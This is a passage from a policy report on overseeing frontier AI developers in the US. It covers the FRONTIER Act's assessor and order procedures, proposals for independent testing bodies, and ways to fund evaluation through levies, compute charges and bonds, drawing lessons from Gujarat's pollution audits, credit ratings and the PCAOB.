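The bill would not cover some developers that might matter. It would not require a safety framework or an audit from a company that had spent $12 billion on a model but sold nothing, even if its staff used the model every day. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so the law would not cover a dangerous model that a more efficient developer had trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

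#### From a bad finding to an order

No assessment would have to come before a release. The assessor would follow the developer's work continuously and report at least every six months. Suppose its March report found the hypothetical developer's safety measures adequate. On May 25 it learns of the water-plant result and decides that its earlier finding no longer holds. The bill sets the following timetable:

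1. The assessor has seven days to send a supplemental report to the developer and to the under secretary of commerce for AI security, a new official who would run the scheme. It does so on June 1.
2. The developer has until June 8 to tell the assessor what it will do.
3. The assessor then has up to seven days, until June 15, to give its opinion on whether that is enough.
4. The developer must send its response and the assessor's opinion to the under secretary by June 22.

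The model could be on sale throughout this time. The developer could face a penalty of up to $1 million for each day that it refused access or missed a deadline, or for misrepresenting the facts in certain reports. Rejecting the assessor's advice would not by itself lead to a penalty. The hypothetical developer takes in about $55 million a day, so the maximum penalty for a single violation would be less than 2 percent of one day's revenue.

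The assessor would also have to apply an unusual standard. A developer's measures are acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. If B is the expected benefit, p the probability of a catastrophe and L the resulting loss, the model passes when

B > pL.

Suppose the hypothetical model would bring benefits worth $10 billion and has a 1 percent chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. The expected loss is $1 billion, so the model passes. It would pass even if the developer refused to install a $20 million filter that would halve the risk, preventing $500 million in expected harm. The bill's test compares total benefits with total risk and does not measure whether the next safeguard is worth its cost. The department could partly fix this through the minimum requirements it must write for safety frameworks. But an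 assessor would still have to estimate p, and a tenfold error could reverse the result.

Only the Secretary of Commerce could order the developer to withdraw the model, and only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. An assessor that reached the same conclusion would have to alert the secretary within 72 hours. In the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days, and the secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding. The developer could seek a rapid hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to the federal courts in Washington. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million a day for each violation. The order would normally cover modified versions of the model too, so the developer could not avoid it with a little extra training.

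This power might not cover the water-plant failure. A court might accept that a model which gives criminals a working attack poses an imminent risk, or it might hold that the risk isn't imminent until somebody plans to use the attack. In the second case, the secretary could not act, even though the assessor considered the safeguards inadequate. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed the assessor model and supports the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps in their safeguards early.

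Political control is also a concern. The secretary serves the president and would need to consult the under secretary but not get their agreement. The secretary would have to prepare a technical assessment only if the secretary had already published applicable methods. But the bill would require a written factual basis for a final order and conditions for lifting any order. It would also make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could not reimpose the June restrictions on that ground without giving the developer a hearing, although it might still use export controls for other reasons.

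#### What keeps an assessor honest

The developer would choose its assessor and could look for a lenient one. The bill's main safeguard against this is the licence. To get one, an assessor would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry, explain its methods and disclose its funding. The department would revoke the licence if the assessor misled the government, lost its independence or approved a model whose safeguards proved inadequate. In the last case, the assessor could keep its licence only by proving that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out.

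This rule gives assessors a strong reason to write down bad news. It may also encourage them to protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness, which would make the serious ones harder to find. Under the bill, victims could sue an assessor only over a death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. Assessors might refuse the work without some protection, since one disaster could lead to claims worth more than their entire business. But with this much protection, the public would depend on the department to notice poor work.

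In 2025, Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked in the White House, proposed that government authorise private bodies to certify frontier developers. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This protection could attract companies without a mandate, but it would also reduce the share of harm that a developer expected to pay for. If a criminal used the hypothetical model against a water plant, the victims might have no claim against its certified developer. The certifying body would then have to require the precautions that developers might otherwise have taken for fear of being sued.

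The United States may not need a market of private assessors. Khan notes that governments usually use them when officials cannot handle the volume of work, as in the security reviews of cloud services that federal agencies buy. There are only about five leading AI developers. Government evaluators might be quicker to set up, easier to keep independent and better able to access classified information. A private market would make more sense if the number of models grew, or if Congress kept CAISI too small to do the work itself.

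Private assessors also raise less of a constitutional problem than a self-regulatory organization, because they would only give opinions and the secretary would issue any binding orders. But they would take time to establish. If the bill became law on July 1, 2027, the department would have until late December to write its licensing rules. If it licensed the first available assessor in April 2028, the largest developers would have until April 2029 to hire one. Khan warns that under OpenAI's plan Congress might cancel state laws before the federal system worked. The FRONTIER Act would pose the same risk if its limits on state laws took effect at once.

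### Standards, tools and tests in separate hands

Nguyen and colleagues, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, consider a FINRA-style body reasonable but think its success will depend on how it handles money, access and secrets. They would separate three jobs from the start. A standards body would define "safe" and "tested" without taking any money from AI companies. The companies would pay for shared test tools, which an engineering group such as MLCommons could maintain. Institutions with a record of public service would run the evaluations. For example, the RAND Corporation could contribute its experience with classified research, and the Center for Democracy & Technology could contribute its knowledge of civil rights.

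The hypothetical developer could then help pay for the practice water plant that its model attacked, but it could not fund the people who decided how many successful attacks were too many. Separating the funding in this way addresses capture more directly than balancing seats on a board. However, a government or foundation that replaced industry funding could later withdraw its money. Developers could also keep some influence through the tools they helped pay for. A practice plant with unrealistically strong defences would make every model look safer, so the evaluators would need the right to change it.

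The design also ties funding to access. Each developer would sign a multi-year agreement covering both its payments and access to its models, including those it used internally. After the water-plant finding, the developer could not quietly restrict the testers' accounts while continuing to pay its share. It could still break the whole agreement, but customers and officials would notice.

The test results would need protection. A body that held unreleased models from every leading developer would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, and working instructions for an attack on a water system might be a national security secret. Nguyen and colleagues propose publishing an unclassified rating, giving the developer the confidential findings and restricting the dangerous details to people with security clearance. They want these categories fixed before the first secret finding,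 because governments tend to classify more and more when the limits are vague. A small group of intelligence officials could tell evaluators what attackers were attempting but would not write the tests.

They also want seats for allied governments and public-interest groups, and protected funding for tests in areas such as privacy. Officials in Brussels or Tokyo may not trust a safety rating from an American body funded by AI companies. A broader membership might make the rating more useful abroad, but giving more people a say could slow decisions that developers want within days.

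Nguyen and colleagues do not specify who could stop the hypothetical release or hear an appeal. They argue that the science of testing is too immature for firm verdicts on a particular model, so evaluators should instead certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring. Such certification would be a fair way to judge whether the developer responds well to the water-plant failure, but would not settle whether the model can go on sale on June 1. A law would still have to give that decision to someone, perhaps the supervisor in Thomas's design or the Secretary of Commerce.

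### The state of play in December 2026

Congress had enacted none of these designs by early December. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the FRONTIER Act, which went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on July 23, with the Science Committee sharing jurisdiction. Saxena reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and thought Congress could combine the bill with others for a December floor vote. Coverage from late November describes a rewrite of the bill but no hearing or vote. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before January 3, 2027.

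The rewrite could end the bill's bipartisan support. The July version would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. It would leave states free to regulate businesses that use AI and to protect minors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Trahan's version, which she outlined on November 19, would leave stricter state laws in place, expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits on recursive self-improvement. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

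The change matters because many companies hope to get a single national rulebook in return for accepting audits. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, told a panel on December 1 that the industry's goal should be one consistent standard in all 50 states. On the same panel, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected to the June draft's three-year freeze on state laws, calling three years "a lifetime in AI". *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the panelists still agreed that AI needs more oversight.

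Frank Pallone of New Jersey is in line to lead the committee that holds the bill when Democrats take over in January (Keith, 2026, *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*). Their majorities, at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, are large enough to rewrite the bill in committee but not to make it law alone. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. A version that loses Obernolte's support might therefore pass the House but not the Senate.

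Hendrix and Jackson (2026) note in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* that Democrats will gain the power to subpoena companies and officials. Democrats plan to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. A committee could demand the full test results behind a controversial release without a new law, but it could not order the developer to withdraw the model.

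## Who pays: fees, levies and public budgets

Any body that tests frontier models will need engineers and computers, and several proposals would have the AI industry pay for them. Industry money can bias an evaluator, but how much depends on who selects the evaluator and whether its pay is tied to what it finds.

If a developer hires an evaluator for $2 million a year and can replace it at any time, an evaluator that expected five more years of work could lose $10 million by failing the model. If the developer instead pays the $2 million into a central pool, and a public body picks the evaluator and pays it regardless of the result, the evaluator no longer loses money by failing the model, and the developer pays the same amount as before.

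### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The strongest evidence on these choices comes from a two-year randomised experiment involving factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollution in the plant's waste water and boiler smoke, and reported to the regulator. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the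 most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that qualified for these audits. The researchers randomly placed about half of them under new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
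2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to check a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

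To measure accuracy, the researchers compared each auditor's readings with those from the checks, known as back-checks. For each pollutant they calculated

Δ = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) / standard deviation of back-check readings.

They averaged these scores across the water pollutants and across the air pollutants, then averaged the two results. A score of zero meant the auditor and the back-checkers agreed on average, while a negative score meant the auditor had reported too little pollution. An auditor's pay therefore depended on matching an independent measurement, and the auditor gained nothing by pleasing the plant.

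Under the old rules, auditors often filed false reports. They reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the back-checks found that 59 percent did. Auditors also reported 73 percent of plants as just below the limit, where a reading would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit.

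The new rules cut these false reports by about 80 percent, to between 5 and 6 percent of readings. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more pollution at plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come simply from more honest firms joining the new scheme.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. Most of the drop was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions, so the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose.

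The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where a plant exceeded a limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10 percent where the excess was under 50 percent. Honest audits therefore changed behaviour mainly at plants that had reason to fear a severe penalty.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, though the cost figure left out part of what plants spent on reducing pollution.

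Gujarat adopted the main reforms across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, software now assigns auditors at random and plants pay a fixed amount. Plants therefore fund the audits without choosing their auditors. During the experiment, the researchers raised the money themselves, so the 80 percent result does not come from an industry-funded pool.

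### How far the result carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues believe that every market for outside audits has the same basic conflict of interest, but caution that their results may not hold in other industries. The most useful finding for AI may be that, under the old rules, auditors certified by Gujarat still submitted false reports. The FRONTIER Act would let a developer choose its assessor and would rely on a government licence to keep the assessor honest, but the threat of losing a licence is weak if the government rarely checks the assessor's work.

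Checking that work would be harder for AI, because two honest evaluators can disagree. If a model's safeguards fail 2 percent of the time, a team that makes 50 attempts has about a 36 percent chance of seeing no failures, while a second team might see two. The teams may also differ in skill, so a bonus for agreement could penalize a team for finding a danger the other missed. A platform could instead reward evaluators for what a back-checker can confirm, such as whether they ran every test they reported and whether their logs support their conclusions. It could also repeat a sample of tests with many more attempts.

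The small number of AI developers and evaluators creates another difficulty. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second. If only three evaluators could test a frontier model properly, random assignment would still stop a developer from picking the most lenient, but the regulator could hardly strike one off, because it would lose a third of its testing capacity. An evaluator's staff might also be tempted to go easy on a developer they hope to work for one day, and neither random assignment nor a flat fee would remove that temptation.

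Annual reassignment would waste much of what an evaluator had learned about a company. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to understand a client's books. An oversight platform could appoint an evaluator to a developer for three years and then replace the evaluator, without giving the developer a say in either decision.

The Gujarat regulator also had powers that no American AI agency routinely uses. In the year before the study, the regulator cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten. If a failed AI test led only to a critical report, paying evaluators independently might make their findings more honest without making models much safer.

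### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit ratings show the risk of relaxing oversight because a market has only a few auditors, each with a valuable reputation to protect. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that bundled home loans into bonds would pay a rating agency to grade them. Three agencies dominated the business. The bank could seek opinions from more than one and hire the agency that offered the best grade, so a strict agency risked losing the fee. Many highly rated bonds lost most of their value when homeowners stopped paying.

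Two 2011 studies that Duflo and colleagues cite point to biased ratings. Griffin and Tang examined one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, investments built from pools of loans or bonds. The staff who monitored these products after sale judged them more accurately than the business-oriented staff who rated them, and the gap between the two groups' judgements predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. Their ratings differed more where the company-paid agency had more business at stake. Neither study was a randomised experiment, so other differences between the teams or agencies could explain part of the results.

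In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement that banks would pay credit rating agencies upfront. This weakened the link between the fee and the grade within each deal, but banks still chose their agencies, so a strict agency could lose the next deal. The Gujarat experiment changed both how auditors were chosen and how they were paid.

AI evaluation resembles credit rating more than pollution measurement. A pollution auditor measures what a chimney emits today, while a rating agency estimates whether a borrower will default years later. An AI evaluator likewise has to judge whether a model could help cause a disaster that may never happen. A lenient evaluator could therefore keep a good reputation and collect fees for years before a disaster exposed its mistakes.

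### What each source of money puts at risk

A platform could draw on at least six sources of money. Each gives someone a way to put pressure on the evaluator.

| Source | Who can cut it | What is most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Government appropriations | Legislators and ministers | Long-term work; findings that embarrass the government |
| Philanthropy | A few donors | Work outside the donors' interests |
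| Fees from the developer being judged | That developer | Honest reports of serious faults |
| Membership fees | Companies that leave or vote for a smaller budget | Rules that most members dislike |
| Subscriptions from insurers and business customers | The subscribers | Public access to results; tests for harms to other people |
| Compulsory levy | Legislators or the supervising agency | Independence from the supervisor |

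*Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) examines how such pressures have affected existing institutions. Wallsten, who heads the Technology Policy Institute, a research organisation in Washington, wants to create an independent institute with about 14 scholars and a budget of $12 million a year. It would study competition and regulation rather than test models, but would face much the same funding problems.

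Wallsten considers reliance on a single funder as dangerous as reliance on government, even when the funder means well. One of his examples is Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which depends heavily on the charity Open Philanthropy. Funding alone also doesn't keep an institution open. Oxford University closed its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024 even though the institute still had donors, because, in his account, it did not fit the university's way of managing departments.

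Technology companies provided much of the money for the Partnership on AI, a forum that brings them together with outside groups. Wallsten credits it with a useful database of AI incidents but argues that industry membership bodies tend towards consensus because they need the goodwill of the companies they study. He bases this on his reading of a few cases and does not compare these bodies statistically with ones funded in other ways.

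Insurers might be better customers for accurate tests, because an insurer that covers a hospital's use of AI loses money if an evaluator understates the model's error rate. But the insurer may want to hide the results from rivals, and it has little reason to pay for tests of harms that its policies exclude.

An endowment can protect an institution from its donor once the money has been paid. Meta set up an irrevocable $280 million trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. Meta cannot take the money back if it dislikes a ruling, although the board may still need the company's support when the trust runs low. The drawback is that an endowment must be much larger than the annual budget it funds. At a payout of 4 percent a year, Wallsten's institute would need $300 million, and a testing body spending $50 million a year would need $1.25 billion.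 Wallsten favours combining several sources of money, with legal protections for each.

### How evaluators pay their way now

Taxpayers fund CAISI and UK AISI. Private evaluators have more varied support. METR has relied mainly on donations but also receives computing credits from the AI developers it works with (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*). Faculty, one of Anthropic's embedded evaluators, belongs to a consultancy that does business with Anthropic.

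Computing credits let an evaluator run a developer's model free or at a discount. They create a smaller conflict of interest than cash, since the evaluator can't use them for salaries. But suppose an evaluator has $5 million in donations and uses $2 million in credits to test one company's models. If the company withdrew the credits after a bad report, the evaluator would have to spend 40 percent of its donations to keep testing at the same scale. A law could remove this pressure to report favorably by requiring developers to give every accredited evaluator the same free computing time.

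Hatheway proposes a network of research institutes at universities and non-profits, funded by both government and philanthropy. Some of the money would come from existing technology subsidies. She does not estimate the cost, and annual budget decisions could still disrupt the government's share.

### How the US audit regulator divides its levy

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) shows how a compulsory levy works. Congress created this private, non-profit body in 2002 to oversee the firms that audit companies listed on American stock markets. Listed companies hire and pay their own auditors, and they also pay a levy, the accounting support fee, which funds the PCAOB's inspections of those auditors' work. These inspections are closer to Gujarat's back-checks than to the audits themselves.

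The PCAOB sets an annual budget, which its supervisor, the SEC, must approve. Registration and annual fees cover a small part of it, and a levy on listed companies, brokers and dealers covers most of the rest. This year's budget is $362.1 million and the levy is $306.0 million, of which listed companies owe $280.3 million and brokers and dealers owe $25.7 million (SEC, 2026).

The formula in PCAOB's *Section 7. Funding* divides the companies' part by market value:

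company's share = F × m / M

Listed companies split their total bill for the PCAOB's *Accounting Support Fee* in proportion to each company's average monthly market value in the previous year. Investment companies, such as mutual funds, count at 10 percent of their value. Ordinary companies worth $75 million or less and investment companies worth $500 million or less are generally exempt. Failure to pay violates the law.

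Suppose the companies that pay have a combined value of $70 trillion after that adjustment. A manufacturer worth $70 billion accounts for 0.1 percent of the total, so it owes about $280,000. A mutual fund of the same size owes about $28,000. If every company doubled in value and the total levy stayed the same, neither bill would change.

An AI levy could use the audit levy's formula, with computing power or revenue in place of market value. But thousands of companies pay the audit levy, while only five might pay a levy on frontier developers. If those five split a $50 million budget equally, each would owe $10 million. None could legally refuse to pay after a bad finding, but together they would have a strong reason to lobby for a smaller budget.

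A levy also leaves the PCAOB dependent on its supervisor, the SEC. The SEC approved an 18.4 percent cut in the levy for 2026, and its chairman, Paul Atkins, said the levy "functions as a tax on public companies and broker-dealers." The cut may reflect a real attempt to save money. Federal budget rules also require the PCAOB to hold back $20.6 million of its 2026 budget, according to the SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026), even though listed companies and brokers supply most of its money. The National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) suggests that a new enforcement group at the SEC may take over much of the PCAOB's role in punishing auditors.

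### A charge on computing power

Thomas would spread the cost of his self-regulatory organization beyond AI developers. Companies that supply computing power would pay an assessment and pass the cost on to their customers. This would also raise money from the use of foreign models on American computers and of models that anyone can download. Because many customers would contribute, a single developer would have less financial influence over the organization.

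The organization would propose its own budget, and its supervisor would approve it. Congress would set a minimum and a maximum for the assessment, each as a percentage of spending on computing. The minimum would stop a hostile supervisor from underfunding the organization, and the maximum would limit the organization's growth. Thomas does not suggest percentages for either.

Even a tiny rate would raise a useful amount. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion in capital spending for 2026, according to a count that Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. A charge of 0.01 percent would raise

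$725 billion × 0.0001 = $72.5 million.

The total of about $72 million is more than seven times CAISI's appropriation of up to $10 million. At Thomas's figure of roughly $1 million a year per engineer, it would pay for about 72 engineers, with nothing left for computers or secure offices. Spending half on salaries would pay for 36. The total would also cover deep audits of the leading companies. Brundage and colleagues estimate that their third level of assurance costs several million dollars a year, so five audits at $5 million each would cost $25 million.

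Capital spending is only a rough substitute for the base Thomas has in mind. It includes land, buildings and, for Amazon, delivery warehouses. It also counts a chip in full when a company buys it, while a charge on computing services would raise money over the years customers use the chip. The $725 billion figure leaves out other computing suppliers but includes data centres outside the United States.

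Congress would also need to decide how to treat companies that use their own computers. Google trains its models in its own data centres, while other developers rent much of their computing power. If the charge applied only to rentals, Google would avoid it on its own models, but rivals that rent would pay. The law could prevent this by applying the charge to internal use as well, valued at the market price.

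A percentage charge can also raise more or less money than the work requires. The same four companies' capital spending was about $410 billion in 2025, so a 0.01 percent charge would have raised $41 million that year and 77 percent more in 2026. The number of models that needed testing might not have grown nearly as fast. In a slump, income could fall while dangerous models remained in use.

The SEC avoids much of this problem with the fees it charges companies that register securities for sale. Each year it sets the rate it expects will raise a target amount. For the fiscal year that began in October 2026, the target rose with inflation to about $919 million, but the rate fell from $138.10 to $87.00 per million dollars of securities, according to Mayer Brown's *SEC Filing Fees Are Decreasing To $87.00 Per Million Dollars!* (2026). An AI levy with a $50 million target would have needed a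 rate of about 0.012 percent in 2025 and 0.007 percent in 2026. Congress could also set the floor and ceiling in dollars, and raise them when testing became more expensive.

### Who would bear the charge

The company that sends the payment does not always bear its cost. Thomas expects computing suppliers to pass the whole assessment on to customers, but they could do so only if customers accepted higher prices. For a small charge, economists estimate the customers' share as

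s / (s + d),

where s is the percentage by which suppliers increase their sales when the price rises by 1 percent, and d is the percentage by which customers cut their purchases.

If suppliers can easily build more data centres, s might be 3. With d at 1, customers would bear three-quarters of the charge. If a shortage of chips or electricity reduced s to 0.5, customers would bear a third, and suppliers would absorb the rest through lower profits. These values are invented, but they show why customers might bear more of the charge as a shortage eased and new data centres opened.

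At 0.01 percent, a developer that spent $10 billion a year on computing would pay at most $1 million extra, and a university laboratory that spent $1 million would pay at most $100. Nobody would move a data centre abroad to avoid such a charge. But it would not make developers more careful either, because those with poor safeguards would pay the same rate as those with good ones.

A broad charge would also fall on people who have nothing to do with frontier AI. For example, an online shop that rents ordinary servers might pay a few cents towards testing models for biological risks. Congress could limit the charge to advanced AI chips, which would be fairer to the shop but would lead to disputes over which chips counted.

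Spreading the cost might reduce developers' influence less than Thomas hopes. Google and Meta build frontier models as well as data centres, Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. The largest payers would therefore have a stake in the test results. They could not withhold a compulsory payment over a single finding, but they could lobby Congress to lower the floor.

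## Bonds: borrowing for oversight and putting money at risk

A levy raises money for oversight one year at a time. A bond can raise several years of that money at once, or set aside a sum that somebody loses if a developer breaks a rule or a model causes a disaster. An ordinary bond is a loan from investors that the borrower repays with interest. An assurance bond works more like the deposit on a rented flat, and a catastrophe bond more like insurance.

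| Type of bond | Who puts up the money | When they lose it | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Investors | The borrower fails to repay | Raising money early |
| Social impact | Investors | The service they fund misses its target | Raising money and rewarding results |
| Assurance | The developer | The developer breaks a stated condition | Deterring breaches |
| Catastrophe | Investors | A defined disaster occurs | Paying for harm |

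At least two published proposals would apply catastrophe bonds to AI. The precedents for the other three types of bond come from vaccination, prisons and environmental law, so using them for AI testing is an extrapolation.

### Borrowing against future payments

Suppose a government borrows $500 million to build a secure testing centre and repays it in equal instalments over ten years at 4.5 percent interest. Each year it owes

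$500 million × 0.045 / (1 − 1.045^−10) ≈ $63 million.

The payments total about $632 million, including $132 million in interest. Borrowing lets the centre open years before the government could have saved the money, but someone has to pay $63 million every year, more than six times CAISI's appropriation. A levy on the industry could cover the payments, though that money would then be unavailable for salaries.

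The International Finance Facility for Immunisation has borrowed in a similar way since 2006. Donor governments sign legally binding promises to pay fixed sums over many years. The facility sells "vaccine bonds" to investors and passes the proceeds to Gavi, which funds vaccination in poorer countries. The facility repays the investors as the donors' money arrives. It has raised nearly $10 billion. Borrowing suits vaccination because a child vaccinated this year is protected next year, and so are the people that child might have infected.

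Some spending on AI oversight is also worth more if it comes early. For example, a reliable test for a dangerous ability is most useful if it is ready before any model has that ability. But much of a testing centre's equipment would become obsolete before the loan was repaid. If evaluators replaced their chips five years into a ten-year loan, taxpayers would spend another five years paying for hardware nobody used. Borrowing is therefore better suited to secure buildings than to chips, and least suited to salaries.

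The pledges also protect investors more than evaluators. Once a government has spent the $500 million, it must keep paying bondholders, but it can still cut funding for the centre's running costs. A testing body might gain more from binding ten-year government pledges to pay its annual budget than from bonds, because it would have steady funding without owing interest.

### Paying investors for results

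In a social impact bond, investors pay for a public service in advance, and the government repays them only if the service meets a target. The first one began in 2010 at Peterborough prison in England and funded the One Service, which supported men for up to a year after they served short sentences. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Social Impact Bond Payment by Results Pilot at HMP Peterborough*, investors would receive an early payment if reconvictions in any one group of released prisoners fell by 10 percent compared with similar prisoners elsewhere. Otherwise, they would be paid only if reconvictions fell by 7.5 percent across the whole pilot.

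Reconvictions fell by 8.4 percent in the first group and 9.7 percent in the second. Neither fall was large enough to trigger an early payment, but the combined figure of 9.0 percent passed the lower threshold. The 17 investors got their money back with a return of just over 3 percent a year, according to the Barrow Cadbury Trust's *Peterborough social impact bond shown to cut reoffending and make investor returns*. The government moved a third group to an ordinary fee because a national reform of probation had introduced compulsory supervision for the same prisoners.

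These percentages are less certain than they look. Dorsett (2017), in *HMP Peterborough Social Impact Bond*, tested how much the results depended on which prisoners were counted. Using a slightly different set of comparison prisons, he estimated a fall of 6.7 percent for the second group under one definition and 12.7 percent under another, although the difference was not statistically significant. His estimates for the first group, falls of about 7 percent, were compatible with anything from a fall of about 17 percent to a rise of 3 percent. An earlier attempt to replicate the official first-group result had found a fall of only 2.6 percent. When payment depends on a fixed threshold, the choice between reasonable methods can decide whether investors make a profit or lose everything.

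The pilot may not have brought in much new money either. *Peterborough prison and social impact bonds*, by the Howard League, a penal reform charity, notes that most of the pilot's funding came from charitable trusts and the Big Lottery, which often support such projects without any promise of a return. The League also doubts that anyone has shown the bond to be cheaper than paying for the service through taxes.

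AI testing would be much harder to judge than the One Service. Peterborough had roughly 1,000 prisoners in each group, frequent reconvictions, and other prisons to compare them with. An AI disaster might never happen, and there is no second world without the testing programme. Suppose a programme halves the yearly chance of a disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent. The chance of five years without one is

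with the programme: 0.99^5 ≈ 95 percent

without it: 0.98^5 ≈ 90 percent.

If the government paid investors whenever five years passed without a disaster, investors would collect nine times in ten even if the programme did nothing. The absence of a disaster is therefore a poor basis for payment, because it is nearly as likely without the programme as with it.

A better target would be one that evaluators can meet or miss within a few months. For example, an independent team could hide 20 known faults in test versions of a model, and investors would get their money back if the evaluators found at least 16. This would measure the evaluators' skill, and the government could repeat the test with new faults. It would not measure whether developers acted on the results of real tests, which evaluators cannot control.

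### Deposits that a developer can lose

Costanza and Perrings (1990), in *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management*, proposed that companies deposit their own money before doing something that might damage the environment. The deposit would equal the best current estimate of the largest damage the activity could cause. It would earn interest in an escrow account, where neither side could spend it freely. The company would get the deposit back, with part of the interest, only if it proved that the damage had not occurred or would not occur. Otherwise the money would pay for repairs and compensate victims.

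The bond reverses the usual burden of proof. A regulator normally has to show that a company caused harm, which may be impossible when the science is unsettled. A company that posts the bond can't use that money until it resolves the doubt, so it has a reason to pay for research.

A worst-case deposit is feasible for a mine that might cost $50 million to clean up. The worst case for a frontier model could cost more than any developer owns. A smaller bond could still deter a developer from breaking a particular safety rule, such as a ban on releasing a model before outside tests. Let G be what the developer gains from the breach, p the chance that the overseer detects and proves it, and B the amount the developer forfeits. If the developer cares only about its average profit, the bond deters the breach when

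p × B > G.

If the breach is worth $50 million to the developer and the overseer would catch one in four, the bond must exceed $200 million. If better evaluation raises the chance of detection to one in two, a bond just over $100 million is enough. By the same calculation, existing fines may deter little. At a one-in-four chance of detection, California's maximum fine of $1 million would cost a developer $250,000 on average, far less than the $50 million it would gain from the breach.

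A large fine would deter a solvent company about as well as a bond of the same size. The bond's advantage is that the overseer already holds the money, so the developer can't avoid paying by spending it, moving it abroad or going bankrupt.

Tying up money in a bond costs the developer even if it never breaks a rule. *The 4P Approach to Dealing with Scientific Uncertainty* (Costanza and Cornwell, 1992) describes this cost as the difference between the interest on the deposit and what the company could have earned elsewhere. Costanza and Cornwell expected it to be minimal on average, but a fast-growing AI developer may have better uses for its cash than most companies. If the deposit earns 4 percent and the developer could have earned 12 percent, a $200 million bond costs it $16 million a year.

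The developer could instead pay a surety company to guarantee the bond. Costanza and Cornwell put the usual fee at 1 to 5 percent of the bond's value, or $2 million to $10 million for a $200 million bond. If a surety company has to pay out, it normally recovers the money from its customer, so the developer would still bear the loss. Surety companies would also have a reason to refuse a developer they thought likely to cheat or go bankrupt.

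If five developers each deposited cash, doubling the chance of detection would save them a combined $40 million a year, four times CAISI's budget. That saving could help pay for the better evaluation. But it depends on the law reducing the bond when detection improves. If Congress fixed the bond at $100 million, each developer would prefer weaker evaluators, because a breach is more profitable when it is less likely to be detected.

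G is also uncertain. A developer that released a model two months before its rivals might gain $1 billion, and if the chance of detection were one in four, the bond would need to exceed $4 billion. The overseer would have to estimate that gain from the developer's own sales forecasts, so it should set the bond with a wide margin.

Experimental support for assurance bonds is slight. In *An experimental analysis of the effectiveness of an environmental assurance bonding system* (Cornwell and Costanza, 1994), volunteers ran a simulated company for 60 simulated years, choosing how much to produce and how much to spend on reducing waste. At first they paid for environmental damage after it happened. At a random point between years 20 and 40, the game switched to a refundable bond paid in advance. Preliminary results showed more profit per unit of waste under the bond. But the bond always came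 second, so players may have done better partly because they had practised. The company's money was also simulated, and the experiment did not include legal disputes over the refund.

### Bonds for mines and wells

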